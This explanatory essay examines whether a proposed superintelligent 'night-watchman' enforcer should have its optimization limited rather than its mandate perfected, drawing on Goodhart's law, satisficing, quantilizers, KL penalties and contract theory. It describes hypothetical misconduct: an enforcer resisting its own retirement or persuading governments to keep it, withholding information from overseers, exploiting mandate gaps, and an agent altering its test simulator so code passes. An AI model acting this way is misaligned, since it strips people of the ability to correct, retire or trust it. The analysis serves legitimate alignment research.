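# Limiting how hard an AI enforcer pursues its mandate, as an alternative to perfecting the text

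## What does it mean to limit how hard an AI enforcer pursues its mandate?

An AI enforcer is a proposed system that would hold states and people to a small set of common rules, called the framework, so that parties with different values can live side by side without agreeing on much else. Its mandate is the written statement of what it must do, may do and may not do. In most proposals, the enforcer is an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far more capable than any person or government. Gaps in the text are an old problem in legal drafting, but they matter more here because a system able to restrain whole states is probably also able to find the gaps in its mandate and act on them. One response is to write a better mandate. Another, much less developed, is to accept an imperfect mandate and limit how hard the system pursues it.

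### The night-watchman proposal

The idea of a minimal enforcer comes from political theory. Robert Nozick popularized the "night-watchman state", a government that protects people from violence and theft, keeps its own monopoly on force, and does nothing else. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an online essay by someone who works on aligning AI systems, applies the idea to relations between states. In the essay, a leading power, or a coalition that might include the United States and China, would build a superhuman system whose only job is to keep world peace. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about nearly the same idea, under nearly the same name, in 2022.

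The single job has quite a few parts. The system would watch the world closely enough to stop invasions, genocides and the release of engineered viruses, but leave one-off murders to national police. It would block or audit any training run that might produce a rival ASI, and it would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures the parties agreed on when they created it. It would also stop premature claims to outer space, "underhanded" negotiating tactics such as extortion, and lock-in, where an important feature of the long-term future becomes very hard to change. One commenter objected that this is much more than a night watchman's work, and that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense.

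In the essay's example of how the enforcer would act, Russia is preparing to invade Poland. The system tells Russia that the invasion will fail. If Russia goes ahead anyway, the system destroys Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

The parties would write explicit compromises into the mandate for disputes they can foresee, possibly including an exception for Taiwan to win China's agreement. For disputes they can't foresee, a body of humans, AIs or AI-assisted humans could interpret the rules as courts interpret statutes. Alternatively, the enforcer could have instructions for resolving doubts itself, for instance by simulating a named panel of people and doing what they would agree on, or by working out a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength. Changing the enforcer's duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the world's major powers. The rule would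 not name those powers, because the United States and China may no longer matter much in a hundred years.

No such enforcer exists. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, had proposed delaying the development of superintelligence until 2040. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, treats bounded superintelligent authority as a prospective case and finds no established literature on it. The best-developed treaty draft in the area relies on states rather than an AI enforcer. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), states would apply sanctions and, if other methods failed, carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says it is an open question whether an assuredly safe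 superintelligent agent is possible even in principle, but adds that humanity might need one as a defence against a rogue system.

The night-watchman essay sets this last question aside and assumes that developers have learned to build AI they can trust. Gaps in the mandate matter much less if a trusted system understands what the drafters meant and acts on that, but every gap remains if it faithfully follows the agreed text. A commenter on the essay raised this ambiguity. The essay's own plan fits the second reading better, since it has rival powers verify that developers trained the system on the agreed document and nothing else.

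### Two clauses and their gaps

Two of the duties carry most of the weight. Written as clauses, they would run roughly like this:

- Clause A: the enforcer shall prevent large-scale attacks by one state on another.
- Clause B: the enforcer shall prevent actions that would take away its ability to carry out clause A.

Clause A is clear enough when tanks are crossing a border. Another commenter on *A night-watchman ASI* asked what happens if the Chinese government sends police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Beijing would call that law enforcement within one state, Taipei would call it an attack, and the clause gives no way to decide between them. The usual worry is that an aggressor will exploit this gap, but the enforcer could exploit it too. Suppose the system counts a year as a success when no attack meeting the definition occurs, and police operations fall outside the definition.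 Helping a large state absorb its small neighbour through arrests and court orders would then serve the system's goal very well, though none of the signatories wanted that when they agreed to clause A, because a likely target would no longer exist to be attacked in any later year.

Clause B directs the enforcer to preserve its own ability to enforce, because an enforcer that any aggressor can switch off protects nobody. Suppose a peaceful movement forms to retire the enforcer by the agreed procedure. Retirement would take away its ability to carry out clause A, so on a plain reading clause B requires the enforcer to prevent it. The essay's exception for procedures agreed in advance would cover the major powers' final decision, but it is much less certain to cover the marches, newspapers and election campaigns that lead up to that decision. The enforcer could also defeat the movement without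 using force. Retirement requires a consensus, so a system more persuasive than any diplomat would only have to keep one government doubtful.

This matters because the power to retire the enforcer is the main safeguard against any other errors in the mandate. Rost requires that the governed be able to shut down or correct any governing AI, and asks for a technical guarantee of this as well as a legal one. Pursuing clause B hard enough works against that requirement. Clause B also has no obvious finishing point. A year without an attack looks like success under clause A, but the enforcer can always make its ability to act a little more secure, through more surveillance, more computing power, and fewer laboratories that might build a rival.

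Later versions of the idea have kept the clause. In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a proposal for governing space settlement from the research organisation Forethought, every probe leaving the solar system carries an enforcer with a decisive strategic advantage over the colony it travels with. The essay warns that a code that is too expansive and too hard to update may close off moral and social progress, while rogue actors will get around the letter of one that is too minimal. The essay would probably oppose its own scheme without strong guarantees that the enforcer would enforce the narrow code and nothing more.

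### Why hard pursuit makes gaps worse

A count of attacks is only a proxy for peace. A proxy is the goal as written or measured, as distinct from what the people who set it want. Proxies are unavoidable in AI because a system can only work towards an objective that someone has stated or measured. *Culture in the Code* (2026), an anthropological critique of AI's assumptions, describes how something is lost twice, because the objective is a proxy for a goal and the goal already represents somebody's values imperfectly.

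A proxy can be useful for years. For example, ordinary foreign policies that lead to fewer attacks mostly also lead to a more peaceful world. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what its authors want once someone strongly optimizes for it. Optimization pressure is how strongly a system selects actions for their score on its goal, compared with what it would otherwise have done.

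A small calculation shows why the pressure matters. Imagine a planner that drafts plans for carrying out clause A, scores each by the number of attacks it expects, and adopts the best. Say that one plan in 100,000 exploits a gap, like the plan for absorbing the small neighbour, and that such plans outscore all the honest ones. If the planner drafts 10 plans and takes the best, the chance that an exploiting plan is among them is about one in 10,000. The winner will almost certainly be a decent, ordinary plan. If the planner drafts a million, it should expect about ten exploiting plans in the pile, and the chance of there being none is less than one in 20,000. One of them wins. The mandate is the same in both cases, and so is the planner's attitude to it, which involves no malice and no wish to cheat. Only the amount of searching has changed. (The million will also contain better honest plans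 than the ten, and an enforcer that searches less gives those up.)

The problem remains even when the score includes everything people care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) illustrates this with a kitchen scored on both meals prepared and customer satisfaction. The score rises whenever either one rises, but the highest score physically possible comes when the kitchen sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. If the two quantities were "attacks prevented" and "freedom of states to run their own affairs", the result would be a very safe world in which no state decides anything. The example is a diagram from a theoretical model that is not meant to represent real conditions perfectly, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it would.

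*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can robustly build the intended goal into an AI system, however good the specification. Under strong optimization, it argues, the plausible default is that a higher score on the proxy eventually means a worse result for the developer. Nobody can locate that turning point in advance, so the paper calls for a principled limit on optimization before a system reaches it. The argument relies heavily on this reversal being plausible, but the difficulty of locating the turning point is hard to dismiss for an enforcer, which cannot run a trial war to see where its mandate fails.

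### Two remedies

AI researchers have long treated how a goal is worded and how it is pursued as separate problems. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) named two main obstacles: specifying the right objective, and designing systems that avoid unintended behaviour even when the objective does not match the designer's intent.

Drafting is the remedy for the first obstacle. Drafters add definitions ("attack includes armed police operations"), exceptions ("clause B does not apply to peaceful campaigns for retirement") and prohibitions ("the enforcer shall not lobby governments about its own future"). This is familiar work for lawyers and diplomats, and people have begun to do it for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full draft behind the MIRI summary, includes a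 commentary and a discussion of precedents for each article, and acknowledges that many of its numbers need further study. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents that refuse any instruction that breaches a designated treaty. It lists the risk that these agents will exploit loopholes as one of the hurdles, and suggests that the ordinary law of treaty interpretation and special adjudicating bodies could help. Whether drafting can ever go far enough is a separate question, but each kind of addition above fixes a gap that somebody had already noticed.

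Limiting how hard an AI enforcer pursues its mandate is a response to gaps in the text that nobody has noticed. This is different from keeping the mandate short. The night-watchman proposal gives its enforcer a narrow job, but an enforcer can still put unlimited effort into a narrow job. A guard who did everything possible to reduce the risk of burglary at one building would end up searching every house in the city.

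The idea of stopping at "enough" goes back to the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who described it in his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior* and in 1956 named it satisficing, from "satisfy" and "suffice". To satisfice is to accept any option that meets a set standard instead of seeking the best one. Simon was mainly explaining how people decide when they lack the information or computing ability to find the best option. Those limits force a human official to stop searching, but an AI enforcer could continue for much longer, so someone has to build in a stopping point.

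AI alignment researchers use the term "mild optimization" for the general aim of designing systems that pursue a goal without pushing it to the extreme. Their stock example is a system instructed to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. It does not keep repainting the car to make it very slightly pinker, or take over the paint industry in case the first coat fails. Under clause B, a mild enforcer would guard its own machines and leave the marchers alone, even if nobody had written an exception for marches.

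There are several ways to try for this, and they act on different parts of the system.

Setting a standard for what counts as enough changes how the enforcer chooses. It might accept any plan that gives at least a 95% chance of a year without a large-scale attack, and then stop searching. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which applies post-growth economics to AI, recommends setting several such thresholds at once and not trading one off against another. An enforcer could have one threshold for peace and another for self-government, so that extra safety could not make up for lost freedom. The paper argues that a dystopian outcome is harder to imagine with an AI that aims for enough than with one that maximizes GDP. That argument is a reason to investigate the idea, but it is not yet evidence that the idea works.

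A capped goal changes the enforcer's score, which stops rising once the enforcer has achieved a stated amount, but leaves its rule for choosing actions the same. A machine can still try as hard as possible to reach a capped score, so the cap and the standard can differ for a machine even though they sound like the same thing in everyday speech.

A restriction on methods limits what the enforcer may do, no matter how well other actions would score. The warning to Russia followed by the bloodless destruction of weapons is an informal version, and the night-watchman essay also considers an enforcer that works only through diplomacy. A more technical version is the quantilizer, a decision rule that picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* mentions it as a possible path forward. Restricting methods still involves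 some drafting, since someone has to write the restrictions down. But a prohibition rules out only a known abuse, while a restriction to trusted methods rules out everything unfamiliar, including abuses that nobody has imagined.

Finally, a budget limits the effort, resources or time that the enforcer may spend. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* suggests compute budgets and limits on data centres' energy use. The enforcer in the night-watchman proposal, by contrast, would improve itself recursively and might earn resources in the world economy, because the plan depends on its staying far ahead of every rival.

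## Can a mandate be drafted completely enough to withstand strong optimization?

### What drafting does well

Any limit on the enforcer's effort has drawbacks, so it makes sense to ask first whether a better text would be enough on its own. Every government can read a written mandate before signing, argue over single words, and cite the agreed version in later disputes. Nobody can do that with goals that a neural network has learned in training. *Treaty-Following AI* builds on this advantage by treating the treaty as a stable, certified text to which states can hold one another's AI agents.

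Drafters can also repair a text. *Incomplete Law* (Pistor and Xu, 2003) describes how some people in late nineteenth-century Germany connected their homes to the power lines without paying. The law defined theft as taking someone else's asset, and the German Supreme Court acquitted them because electricity did not fit the legal definition of an asset. In April 1900 the legislature closed that gap by adding a provision on taking energy.

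Drafters can repair some ambiguous wording before it causes harm. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that led a panel of AI models to disagree about whether a given response complied. They then tried rewriting the ambiguous rules and telling the models which method of interpretation to use. Both remedies made the models' judgments significantly more consistent on 5,000 real-world scenarios. Drafters could test clause A the same way before anyone signs, using thousands of invented incidents, such as police officers landing in Taiwan. Readers who agree can still all be wrong, but the test would show the signatories where the wording was loose.

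Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that designers can typically rule out any particular failure once they have identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

### Why the text stays unfinished

The German patch covered energy. When English courts later dealt with fraudulent use of telephone lines, they refused to extend the case law on electricity to cover it. New York tried a broader offence, "theft of services", which covers acts ranging from riding public transport without paying to taking energy. The broad wording catches more, but judges then have to decide where it stops. Clause A has the same difficulty, because "large-scale attack" names a kind of harm and somebody must still decide which acts count. A long list of acts would be more precise but would miss any act nobody thought to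 include.

Pistor and Xu call a law complete only if it unambiguously settles every relevant case and everyone subject to it agrees on what it means. They argue that no general law can meet this standard, and that laws are bound to be less complete than contracts because they apply to more people, in more varied situations, for longer. Rapid technological change makes laws even less complete. All of these problems apply to a mandate that covers the whole world, is meant to last for generations, and is carried out by a system that keeps improving itself.

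Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons that contracts are, and that designers should routinely expect this. They start from an ideal that economists call the complete contingent contract, which sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Real agreements fall far short of it. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

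AI assistants could reduce the gaps that arise because people fail to imagine a situation or decide that writing a term for it would cost too much. Other gaps would remain however much assistance the parties had, because sometimes they can't describe a situation unambiguously or can't prove to an outsider that it has occurred. Parties also sometimes leave gaps on purpose. As He and colleagues point out, vague wording helps a law to pass because each side can support the meaning it prefers. Beijing and Taipei might both accept clause A because it doesn't define "state".

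Someone then has to fill the gaps. Pistor and Xu call the authority to interpret a law, adapt it and extend it to new cases "residual lawmaking power", and they compare three institutions that could hold it. Legislatures can take years to change a law. Courts have to wait for someone to bring a case, usually after the harm is done. Regulators watch continuously, open their own investigations and adjust their rules, which makes them the better choice when harm would spread widely and the dangerous acts are regular enough to describe.

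An AI enforcer most resembles a regulator, so this reasoning would give it considerable power over the meaning of its own mandate. But Pistor and Xu assume that legislatures, courts and regulators all aim at social welfare, and they set aside capture and bad incentives. That assumption may not hold for a system pursuing a proxy. If the enforcer had authority to interpret clause B, it would decide what counts as a threat to itself.

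Giving the power to a human panel avoids this in principle. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the capacity to get one's choice carried out. The panel would have formal authority, but it would depend on the enforcer for most of what it knew about the world. A system that expects people to rewrite its goal may withhold information to keep its current one, and people can patch only the gaps they hear about.

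Contract theorists have also proposed weakening incentives instead of improving the text. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, they will drill for the test and neglect creative problem-solving, which nobody can measure well. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a flat salary can be better, even though test scores are easy to reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that self-driving cars may likewise need a weaker reward for speed to protect cooperative driving. Economists who gave up on the complete contract thus arrived at something close to limited pursuit, although a limit on effort must also be drafted and may have gaps of its own.

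### How much information a safe goal needs

None of this measures how far short a mandate would fall. Marklund and colleagues try to do that with a mathematical model, in which a designer's true values give every outcome a score between −1 and 1. The designer can't write these values down exactly, so the agent receives a proxy, which also scores outcomes. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then carries out the plan with the highest expected proxy score. The score depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

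They define a catastrophe by comparing two agents. The first knows nothing about the world or anyone's values, so it is useless but fairly harmless, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies on the floor. The second knows the world perfectly and maximizes a goal unrelated to human values, which makes it far more dangerous because it can competently rearrange everything for an arbitrary purpose. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold between the results these two agents would produce.

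One example is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety settings that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get a code change accepted.

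Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold on average:

information in bits ≥ (1 / a) × D(t ‖ b)

The terms are as follows.

- The information is the mutual information between the true values and the proxy, meaning how much the proxy reveals about the true values. The designer's message to the agent must be at least this long.
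- The attainability, a, measures how reliably a capable agent could produce one particular outcome. For each outcome, take the best chance of success available to an agent that knows its environment, and average this over the environments it might turn out to be in. The highest average for any outcome is a.
- The safety threshold is t.
- The baseline, b, is the average true score from maximizing the best goal unrelated to human values, plus half the standard deviation of that score.
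- D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability t and a coin that lands heads with probability b, and equals t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing this by the attainability gives about 2.3 million bits.

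Almost all of that comes from attainability, and a simple case in the paper shows why. Suppose each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and one in a hundred is safe. Each outcome also has a random label from one to a million, and only outcomes with one particular label will turn out to be possible, but the designer doesn't know which label when writing the goal. The agent will pick the possible outcome that the goal ranks highest, so the goal needs to rank a safe outcome first within every one of the million labels. Raising the chance that a label's top outcome is safe from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits. Because the values of different outcomes are independent, getting one label right doesn't help with the next, so the designer needs at least 2.33 bits for each of the million labels.

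A mandate has this problem with contingencies. The signatories would like Russia and Poland to live in peace under governments of their own choosing. If the enforcer finds it can't achieve that, the mandate has to rank the other possible outcomes, in case the next best is also out of reach.

The 2.3 million bits come to about 290 kilobytes, the size of a short book stored as plain text. English is repetitive, so a real document would need to be several times longer, but a large treaty could probably be that long. However, the inputs are only illustrative. With an attainability of one in a billion, the minimum would be 2.3 billion bits. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues imagine that describing one outcome takes terabytes and that a contingency plan covers millions or billions of outcomes. These are guesses about scale, and nobody has measured the attainability of anything an enforcer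 might do. The theorem also gives only a minimum, so a mandate that meets it could still be unsafe.

### Where the theorem does not apply

The least realistic part is the independence assumption, which implies that learning how people feel about one outcome reveals nothing about how they feel about a nearly identical one. But anyone who knows that Poles object to an invasion on Monday can infer that they would also object to one on Tuesday.

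Theorem 2 relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, while the values of different groups remain independent. The formula stays the same, except that attainability now refers to reaching any outcome in a group. If the enforcer could reach some group one time in ten, the minimum in the example would fall from 2.3 million bits to 23.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping helps so much, arguing that similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, in which case a whole group is no easier to reach than a single member. That may hold for small groups, but "Poland remains independent and at peace" covers a vast number of detailed histories, and some of them will usually be possible when others aren't. The values of different groups are also related in practice. For example, people who object to annexation carried out with tanks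 usually also object to annexation carried out with arrest warrants. Theorem 2 therefore removes only part of the problem with independence. The theorems are more convincing about how contingencies multiply than about how many bits a mandate needs.

Both theorems cover only goals about outcomes. A rule such as "the enforcer shall not lobby governments about its own future" restricts an action directly, so it falls outside them. The treaty-based refusals in *Treaty-Following AI* work the same way. But a system that only refused to do things would never stop an invasion, so the enforcer needs at least one clause about outcomes, such as clause A. Its mandate would combine a goal about outcomes with rules about actions, a mixture that Marklund and colleagues don't analyse.

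The theorems also assume that the designer fixes the goal once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues see correction during use as a promising way out. People could give feedback as they watch the agent work, the agent could ask when it is unsure, and it could learn from its surroundings what people want. An enforcer's mandate could allow all of this, but only if the enforcer cooperates. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that a strongly strategic system might have to be "bought out" of its old goal, and that earlier researchers were not optimistic about designing powerful systems that neither resist nor manipulate such changes. Amendments that require a consensus of major powers would also be slow. (Marklund and colleagues' third theorem, on agents under weaker optimization pressure, is more hopeful.)

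### How a single error can be enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* gives a similar warning without assuming that values are independent. In one example, a railway junction has two trains and two switches, so there are four possible settings. People score the settings 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. Suppose a proxy matches the first three scores but gives the crash a 1. It is right about three of the four settings, but an agent that maximizes it will crash the trains. With twenty switches there are more than a million settings, and a proxy with one wrong score could still lead to a crash.

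This works whenever people regard no state of the world as perfect. If they regard some states as perfect, a fully catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all of those and at least one other. This slightly favors a minimal framework, because its parties might be content with many different worlds. In a continuous world, though, the paper proves that a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that tolerates some error, however small. The proxy matches the true values except for a very thin spike at the worst possible point, which ordinary sampling would almost never hit but a strong optimizer would find.

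As with the kitchen example, the proof shows only that such proxies exist. Training or drafting would be unlikely to produce a thin spike at the worst point, and according to the paper, the most natural proxies are likely to be well aligned under a strict test. Marklund and colleagues make a broader claim, about any proxy with too little information, but it depends on the independence assumption. Neither paper gives the probability that a carefully drafted mandate would fail. The spike is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes to certify a mandate by testing it, because testing clause A on five million invented incidents would tell the drafters a lot about ordinary incidents but very little about the one the enforcer would seek out.

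### Can the enforcer read for purpose?

The best reply to these arguments is that a capable language model doesn't have to read its mandate as literally as a nineteenth-century criminal court read a statute. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a human worker who are both rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot ignores it because its reward doesn't depend on vases, while the worker walks around it because she understands that her contract has unwritten terms. An enforcer that read clause A the way she reads her contract would see that absorbing a small country through arrests defeats the clause's purpose.

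This also weakens the argument about information. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, an agent can learn about people's values from training data as well as from a written specification. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and what they can't stand. A short mandate might be enough if the AI enforcing it already has most of the information the text leaves out.

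Recent evidence that models can read this way is fairly good. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (2025, revised August 2026), Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan tested 13 models on cases where a rule's wording and purpose conflict. In one case, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets disturbing its customers. A well-behaved service dog violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a squawking parrot does the opposite. The first experiment compared four models with 115 people, using both published cases and new ones that were not online when the models' training data ended. Wording and purpose both influenced every model's judgments, much as they influenced people's. Both people and models gave the wording somewhat less weight on the new cases, which is hard to explain by memorization. In later experiments, the models remained sensitive to both wording and purpose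 when the instructions and the answer scale changed.

The models still gave wording more weight than purpose in the published cases, and gave the two nearly equal weight only in the new ones, so an enforcer that judged as they do would pay considerable attention to the letter of its mandate. Models did worse on a related task. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) examined the use of language models to find the ordinary meaning of legal texts, which American federal judges have tried, and found the models' answers not robust enough to treat as authoritative. The two findings are compatible because ordinary meaning is a different question from purpose.

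Reading for purpose can also go too far. He and colleagues describe a dialogue in which GPT-4 operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. The model had heard that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, it shut them in the elevator for their own safety. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but its reading did follow the law's purpose. That reading also gave it a power that the couple would never have granted. An enforcer could read clause B the same way and keep the marchers at home.

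The signatories of a framework also have different reasons for signing, and on Taiwan they have opposite ones, whereas a restaurant has one owner, who knows why dogs are banned. The worker can guess her contract's unwritten terms because she and her employer belong to a community with shared norms and courts to settle hard cases. Even then, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note, what she should do changes if the boxes hold urgent medical equipment or the vase is sacred. States that want only a minimal framework, because they disagree about so much else, have less common ground to draw on.

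An enforcer could also understand a purpose without acting on it. Nunes and colleagues asked models to judge whether someone else had broken a rule. An enforcer that scores its plans by how many attacks it expects could answer every such question correctly and still choose to absorb the neighbour, because its answers would have no effect on the score. The worker avoids the vase partly because she could lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind if she broke it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to predict a community's disapproval and also count it against a plan. No court could fine an enforcer stronger than every state, so its designers would have to build the penalty for disapproval into its goal.

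Suppose a purposive reader rejects plans that violate the spirit of the mandate. The reader's verdict then becomes part of the proxy, and the enforcer can search for plans that get past it. In the earlier example, one plan in 100,000 exploited a gap, so a planner that drafted a million plans could expect ten exploiting plans. If the reader catches 999 of every 1,000 exploiting plans, the chance that at least one survives falls from near certainty to about 1%. But a planner that drafts a billion plans can again expect about ten to survive, and it will adopt one of them if they still outscore the honest plans.

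## When does weaker optimization make a flawed text tolerable?

A planner that searches less is less likely to find a plan that exploits errors in the text, but it also misses good plans. Whether that is a good trade depends mostly on what kind of errors the text contains.

### Measuring optimization pressure

Researchers usually measure optimization pressure by how far a system's behaviour has moved from its default. For a language model, the default might be its behaviour before training on human ratings. For the planner, it is drafting one plan and adopting it without looking at the score. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which appeared earlier as a way to compare two coins. If the default produces a plan with probability Q and the optimized system adopts it with probability P, then

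KL = the sum over all plans of P × ln(P / Q)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A system that behaves exactly as it did by default has a KL of zero. For a planner that takes the best of N plans, the formula becomes

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The formula comes from ranking every plan the planner might draft on a scale from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of N drafts lands at position u with density N × u^(N−1), so the top positions become almost N times as likely as they were for a single draft. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winner's position gives the formula. The result is about 1.4 nats for the best of 10 plans, 3.6 for the best of 100, and 12.8 for the best of a million. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the formula is an upper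 bound. It also warns that the bound, though it grows slowly, keeps rising for as long as the system may draw more samples.

KL is an imperfect measure of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for high scores, uses far more KL than best-of-N sampling for a similar amount of optimization. They advise against using KL to compare different methods.

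A more serious problem for an enforcer is that KL is an average, so a limit on it can still allow a rare action to become far more likely. An enforcer might follow its default in 999 of every 1,000 decisions and, in the other one, take an action whose default probability is one in a billion. That action would be a million times as likely as before, yet the enforcer's KL would be only about 0.013 nats, far below that of a planner choosing the best of ten drafts. Limiting the number of drafts restrains rare actions better, because a planner with ten drafts can never make any plan more than ten times as likely as it was by default.

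### The shape of the errors

Each plan's score is its true value plus an error. In the simplest case, the true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner drafts 1,000 plans and adopts the one with the highest score, which averages about 4.6. Since true values and errors vary equally, half of that is true value on average, so the adopted plan is about 2.3 standard deviations better than a random one. A planner that could see true values directly would gain 3.2 standard deviations. The score makes the plan look twice as good as it is, but searching has still helped, and more searching would help further. Even if the errors had three times the standard deviation of the true values, the best-scoring of 1,000 plans would still gain about 1.0.

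The next example keeps the same true values but changes the errors, so that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for any x above 1.

| Plans drafted | KL in nats | True gain, normal errors | True gain, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

Among 1,000 of these errors, the largest is typically around 30, while nearly all the true values lie between −3 and 3. The planner therefore chooses the plan with the largest error, whose true value is close to that of a plan picked at random. With ten drafts, the errors are usually small enough for true value to affect the choice. Weaker optimization does much better in this example, although the proxy is the same in every row.

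Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both columns. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true value back to where it started. If errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, selection raises true value without limit. (The "catastrophe" of their title is a result no better than the default, which is milder than the catastrophes that Marklund and colleagues have in mind.)

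Their main target was a standard safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers using RLHF train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. They often add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its default behaviour. Kwa and colleagues showed that a system can get around this penalty when scores are heavy-tailed. It moves a small probability, c/t, onto actions that score above some very high level t, which raises its average score by about c, however high t is. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/p), where p is the default chance of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t rises. If p instead shrinks exponentially, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the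 divergence doesn't vanish.

A limit on KL can fail however tight it is, because it permits a system that almost always follows its default behavior but very occasionally does something extreme. Kwa and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that a system under a fixed KL limit would tend to fail this way. In their toy model, once scores are high, the system does best by doing its ordinary work less well and making its exploits more severe.

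They also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, though one was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found none that would make the KL penalty ineffective. A language model that produced the best text from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03. This suggests light-tailed errors, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a mandate for governing states has little in common with a reward model for chat.

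Light tails also don't help if the errors depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normally distributed and the score is exactly right for very good and very bad plans. For mediocre plans, those within one standard deviation of the average, the score includes a normally distributed error with twice the standard deviation of true value. A very high score could then come from an excellent plan or from a mediocre one with a large error. As the score rises, the mediocre plan becomes overwhelmingly more likely, so strong selection picks mediocre plans and the gain in true value disappears.

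An enforcer's mandate probably has this second problem more than the first. The number of attacks in a year can't fall below zero, so a score based on clause A has a ceiling, which limits how far one plan can outscore another. Clause B has no such ceiling. But the errors under clause A are far from independent of true value, since the plan to absorb the small neighbour scores well because it destroys what the clause protects. The reassuring column of the table covers errors that are as likely to favour a good plan as a bad one, so it doesn't cover a gap in a mandate.

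### Goldilocks' Law

The third theorem of Marklund and colleagues comes after two about how much information a safe goal needs, and they call it Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent under limited pressure. They first take the policies that do best, on average, for an agent that knows nothing about its environment or anyone's values. These policies form the default, and the agent starts by picking one of them at random. Its average true value is the baseline, V₀. The agent then learns its environment and chooses a distribution of policies, P, to maximize

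λ × (expected proxy score) − KL(P, default)

λ is the optimization pressure. When λ is zero, the agent keeps to its default. As λ rises, the score counts for more relative to the distance from the default.

By the theorem, if some default policies sometimes turn out better than others in the real environment, then for any information budget, however small, some proxy within that budget beats the baseline at some λ above zero. Weakly optimizing the right proxy can therefore be better than not optimizing at all, even if maximizing that proxy could be catastrophic.

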